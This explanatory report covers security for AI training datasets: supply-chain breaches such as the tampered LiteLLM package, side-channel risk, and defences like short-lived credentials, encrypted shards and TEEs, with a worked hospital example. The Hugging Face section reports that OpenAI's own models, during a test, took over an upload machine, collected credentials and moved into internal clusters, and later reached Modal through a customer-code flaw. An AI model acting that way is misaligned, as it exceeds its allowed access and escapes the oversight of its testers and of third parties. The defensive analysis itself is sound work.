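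Mercor, which pays doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a breach in spring 2026. It blamed a tampered version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services. According to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have up to 4 TB of Mercor's data, but reports that this included customers' datasets were unconfirmed. The gang's claim included 939 GB of source code (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). The total size doesn't show whether the most valuable files were taken, since a set of expert-written answers can be small enough to email. Meta still suspended its work with Mercor (The Next Web, *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026).

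Attackers compromised LiteLLM by tampering with a security scanner that its build system installed automatically, which let them add malicious code to LiteLLM. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes. The number of affected organizations is an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK, which says the estimate needs independent checking.

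Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October, using a key the company had accidentally published in May. The company had removed the file containing it but never revoked the key. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads of the malicious package in roughly two hours.

### A dataset that ran code

Some datasets come with a small program that loads them. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset with such a program to run code on a machine that processed uploads at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The intruder also exploited a flaw in how the site handled configuration files. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder took over the whole machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The company found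 unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets. OpenAI (2026) later said its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test.

Hugging Face's notice doesn't name the weakness that let the intruder take over the whole machine, so a kernel or container flaw may have been involved. Data-loader workers in a training job could be vulnerable to a similar attack if they run code supplied with a dataset.

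| Cause | Case | What was exposed or taken | How it is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open storage | Microsoft, 2023 | 38 TB of private files exposed | Wiz found it; Microsoft confirmed it |
| Unprotected cluster software | ShadowRay, disclosed in 2024 and 2025 | Control of Ray clusters and access to their data | A security firm's investigation |
| Leaked credentials | Fireworks and its customers, 2026 | Parts of datasets, unfinished weights, coding traces, chat transcripts | The companies' own notices |
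| Supply chain | Mercor, 2026 | Up to 4 TB claimed | Mercor confirmed the breach, but not the gang's claim |
| Malicious dataset | Hugging Face, 2026 | Some internal datasets and credentials | Hugging Face's own notice |
| Kernel flaw | Penn State, 2026 | No loss reported | The university's advisory |
| Side channel | None confirmed | | |

As a precaution, Penn State staff disabled the parts of the kernel that Dirty Frag needed. The university's cluster didn't normally load those parts, so staff didn't have to restart any machines (Penn State ICDS, *Security Advisory 2026-05-07*, 2026).

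### Why the missing side-channel cases prove little

No confirmed theft of training data appears to have used a side channel, but one could have gone unnoticed, because companies usually discover a theft when the thief does something visible. Lapsus$ published samples of Mercor's files. The gang that attacked Fireworks wanted to resell access to AI models, which adds charges to the victim's bill. Google's investigators have seen more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, according to Greig.

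A program that times its own memory reads doesn't open the victim's files or log in to the victim's account. It looks like an ordinary job, and few operators are likely to keep the detailed hardware measurements that might reveal it. Suppose that only one in 100 side-channel thefts ever became public. If 20 had happened, the chance of hearing about none of them would be

$$0.99^{20}\approx 82\ \text{percent}.$$

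If half of all ordinary thefts became public, the chance of hearing about none of 20 would be about one in a million. Both detection rates are invented, but the real ones probably differ widely too.

Such thefts yield little, which is a better reason to think they are rare. A stolen storage key can open a whole dataset, while most side channels between jobs reveal only the model's design or the length of a text. Side-channel thefts could become more common as operators close the easier routes. An intelligence service that only wants to know whether one person's record is in a dataset might also find a side channel worthwhile.

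### Measures that work against several routes

Renting a whole server prevents attacks that require another customer on the same machine, including escapes from that customer's virtual machine. A job that needs only two of a server's eight GPUs could then cost up to four times as much. Renting the whole server also doesn't protect customers from flaws in their own code. Modal Labs, a cloud platform that OpenAI's models also reached in July, told Fortune (2026) that the models had exploited a gap in a customer's code and that its own systems weren't at fault.

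Short-lived storage credentials would have limited several of the thefts above. A job can request a credential that expires after an hour, can read only one dataset and works only from the cluster's own network addresses. In October's attack on LiteLLM, the thieves were trying out stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious package. Many one-hour credentials would have expired by then, and the address limit would have stopped anyone outside the cluster from using the rest. But malicious code still running inside the job can use the credential or request a new one. The main drawback is that training may stop if the service that issues credentials fails.

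A developer can also split the dataset into parts, called shards, encrypt each with its own key, and decrypt only the one in use. A brief intrusion then exposes only a small part of the data. For this to work, another machine has to supply the keys one at a time, and the training program must remove each decrypted shard from the page cache after use. The program can no longer mix records from the whole dataset in every batch, so the developer should shuffle the records before making the shards.

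Clearing memory between jobs takes little time. A server that overwrites memory at 100 GB/s can clear 2 TB of host memory in 20 seconds, and GPU memory can be overwritten much faster. The operator also has to erase local disks, which may hold swapped-out records. Encrypting the disks with a temporary key makes erasure almost instant, because deleting the key leaves the contents unreadable. Clearing protects the data from the next user of the server, but not from attacks while the job is running.

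A separate network for training would have kept strangers away from the exposed Ray clusters. 杨 reports that after its breaches, Fireworks moved some of its training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection, and temporarily stopped customers from uploading or downloading training datasets themselves. Engineers on a closed network can't install packages directly from the internet, so the operator has to maintain an internal copy of approved ones. This takes staff time, but it gives staff a chance to catch a tampered package before it reaches the training data.

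Limits on outgoing traffic work best when they list the permitted destinations. An alarm for large transfers is much weaker, because a text dataset is small compared with the checkpoints a job legitimately saves. The operator should allow checkpoints to go only to storage that the data owner controls, and cap traffic on the connection that reports the job's progress.

Logs of dataset reads help to detect a theft and establish its extent. They should be kept on a separate system, because an intruder with root can edit logs on the training machine. Alerts have to cover unusual behaviour as well as failed logins. According to David, Uber, another Fireworks customer, says that an intruder used the supplier's valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering an alert. A training job reads its data in a predictable way, so a fourth full read in a job that needs only three should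 trigger an alert. However, a log of storage reads won't show copying from the page cache.

The simplest measure is to send suppliers less data. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that most of the stolen chat transcripts had no label showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from, which reduces the harm. Fireworks needed six days after first contacting Notion to confirm which data was affected, so customers should keep their own list of what they send to each supplier.

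### What official guidance asks for

*AI Data Security*, the 2025 guidance from the NSA, CISA and their partners, recommends most of these measures in general terms, including access controls, secure storage and protected enclaves for processing. It recommends erasing storage drives before reusing them, but doesn't give similar advice for GPU memory or discuss side channels.

The OWASP AI Exchange, a free guide that security specialists keep updated, treats leaks of training data during development as a separate threat. It recommends keeping sensitive data apart from the rest of the development environment and using confidential computing where available. It mentions hardware side channels mainly as a way to steal a running model.

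RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It includes side channels among 38 types of attack and recommends confidential computing. However, it focuses on weights, and some defences for weights work poorly for datasets. For example, if outgoing traffic is limited so that stealing 1 TB of weights takes a year, 1 GB of text can still be stolen in under nine hours.

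### A hospital group in a rented cluster

Suppose a hospital group wants to fine-tune a public model with eight billion parameters on 200,000 patient notes. At 5 kB each, the notes total 1 GB, or about 250 million tokens. The group prepares them in its own building. It removes names and other identifying details as far as it can, converts the text to tokens and joins them into pieces of equal length. It then shuffles the pieces and encrypts them in 100 shards, each with its own key.

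The group rents a whole server with eight GPUs and runs the job in a TEE, using Intel TDX with cryptographic integrity. A key server in the hospital checks the attestation reports and releases one shard key at a time. The encrypted dataset is small enough for the server to download in full at the start, so the storage credential can expire after 15 minutes.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter and token. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, three passes through the notes take

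$$\frac{6\times 8\times10^{9}\times 3\times 2.5\times10^{8}}{8\times4\times10^{14}}\approx 11{,}250\ \text{seconds}\approx 3.1\ \text{hours}.$$

Confidential computing caused slowdowns of 11 to 24 percent in measurements on B200s, which would add 20 to 45 minutes to this run. If the server cost $40 an hour, the extra time would add $14 to $30 to a bill of about $125. The staff time to prepare the data and set up the key server would cost far more. Patching is also easy because the run is short enough for the group to start with a current kernel and finish before the next update.

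The job uses each shard for about 38 seconds per pass. An intruder with root inside the virtual machine could read about a sixth of the notes in ten minutes, and all of them in just over an hour. The key server should therefore refuse requests that come too quickly or out of order, and alert someone.

Getting the notes out would be harder. If the group caps progress reports at 1 kB per second, that connection can carry only about 11 MB during the run, or some 2,250 uncompressed notes. The finished model could carry more, since at two bytes per parameter it takes up 16 GB, 16 times the size of the notes. If the group uses LoRA and takes home only 50 MB of added matrices, those matrices could hide at most a fifth of the notes, even if malicious code compressed the text to a quarter of its size.

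| Attacker | Main protection | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant | A whole server, cleared before and after the job | Flaws in the provider's shared network and storage |
| Intruder with root inside the virtual machine | Updated kernel, approved packages, one shard at a time, limits on outgoing traffic | Reads every shard decrypted while they are there; may hide some notes in the model |
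| Dishonest operator | TEE and a key server in the hospital | New flaws in TDX; memory accesses that reveal tokens if the processor does the embedding lookups |
| Person with physical access | TEE with cryptographic integrity, and a provider that guards its building | Forged attestation, which could release the shard keys to an unprotected machine |

The same key server also limits the damage from forged attestation, but only if someone responds to its alerts. An attacker who requests the keys at the normal pace would get all the notes in about an hour. The group can make this attack harder by accepting attestation only from the one processor it has rented, though a provider that has extracted that processor's key could still impersonate it.

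When the run ends, the group deletes the shard keys. Any encrypted copies left in the cloud then become unreadable, including ones nobody remembered to delete.
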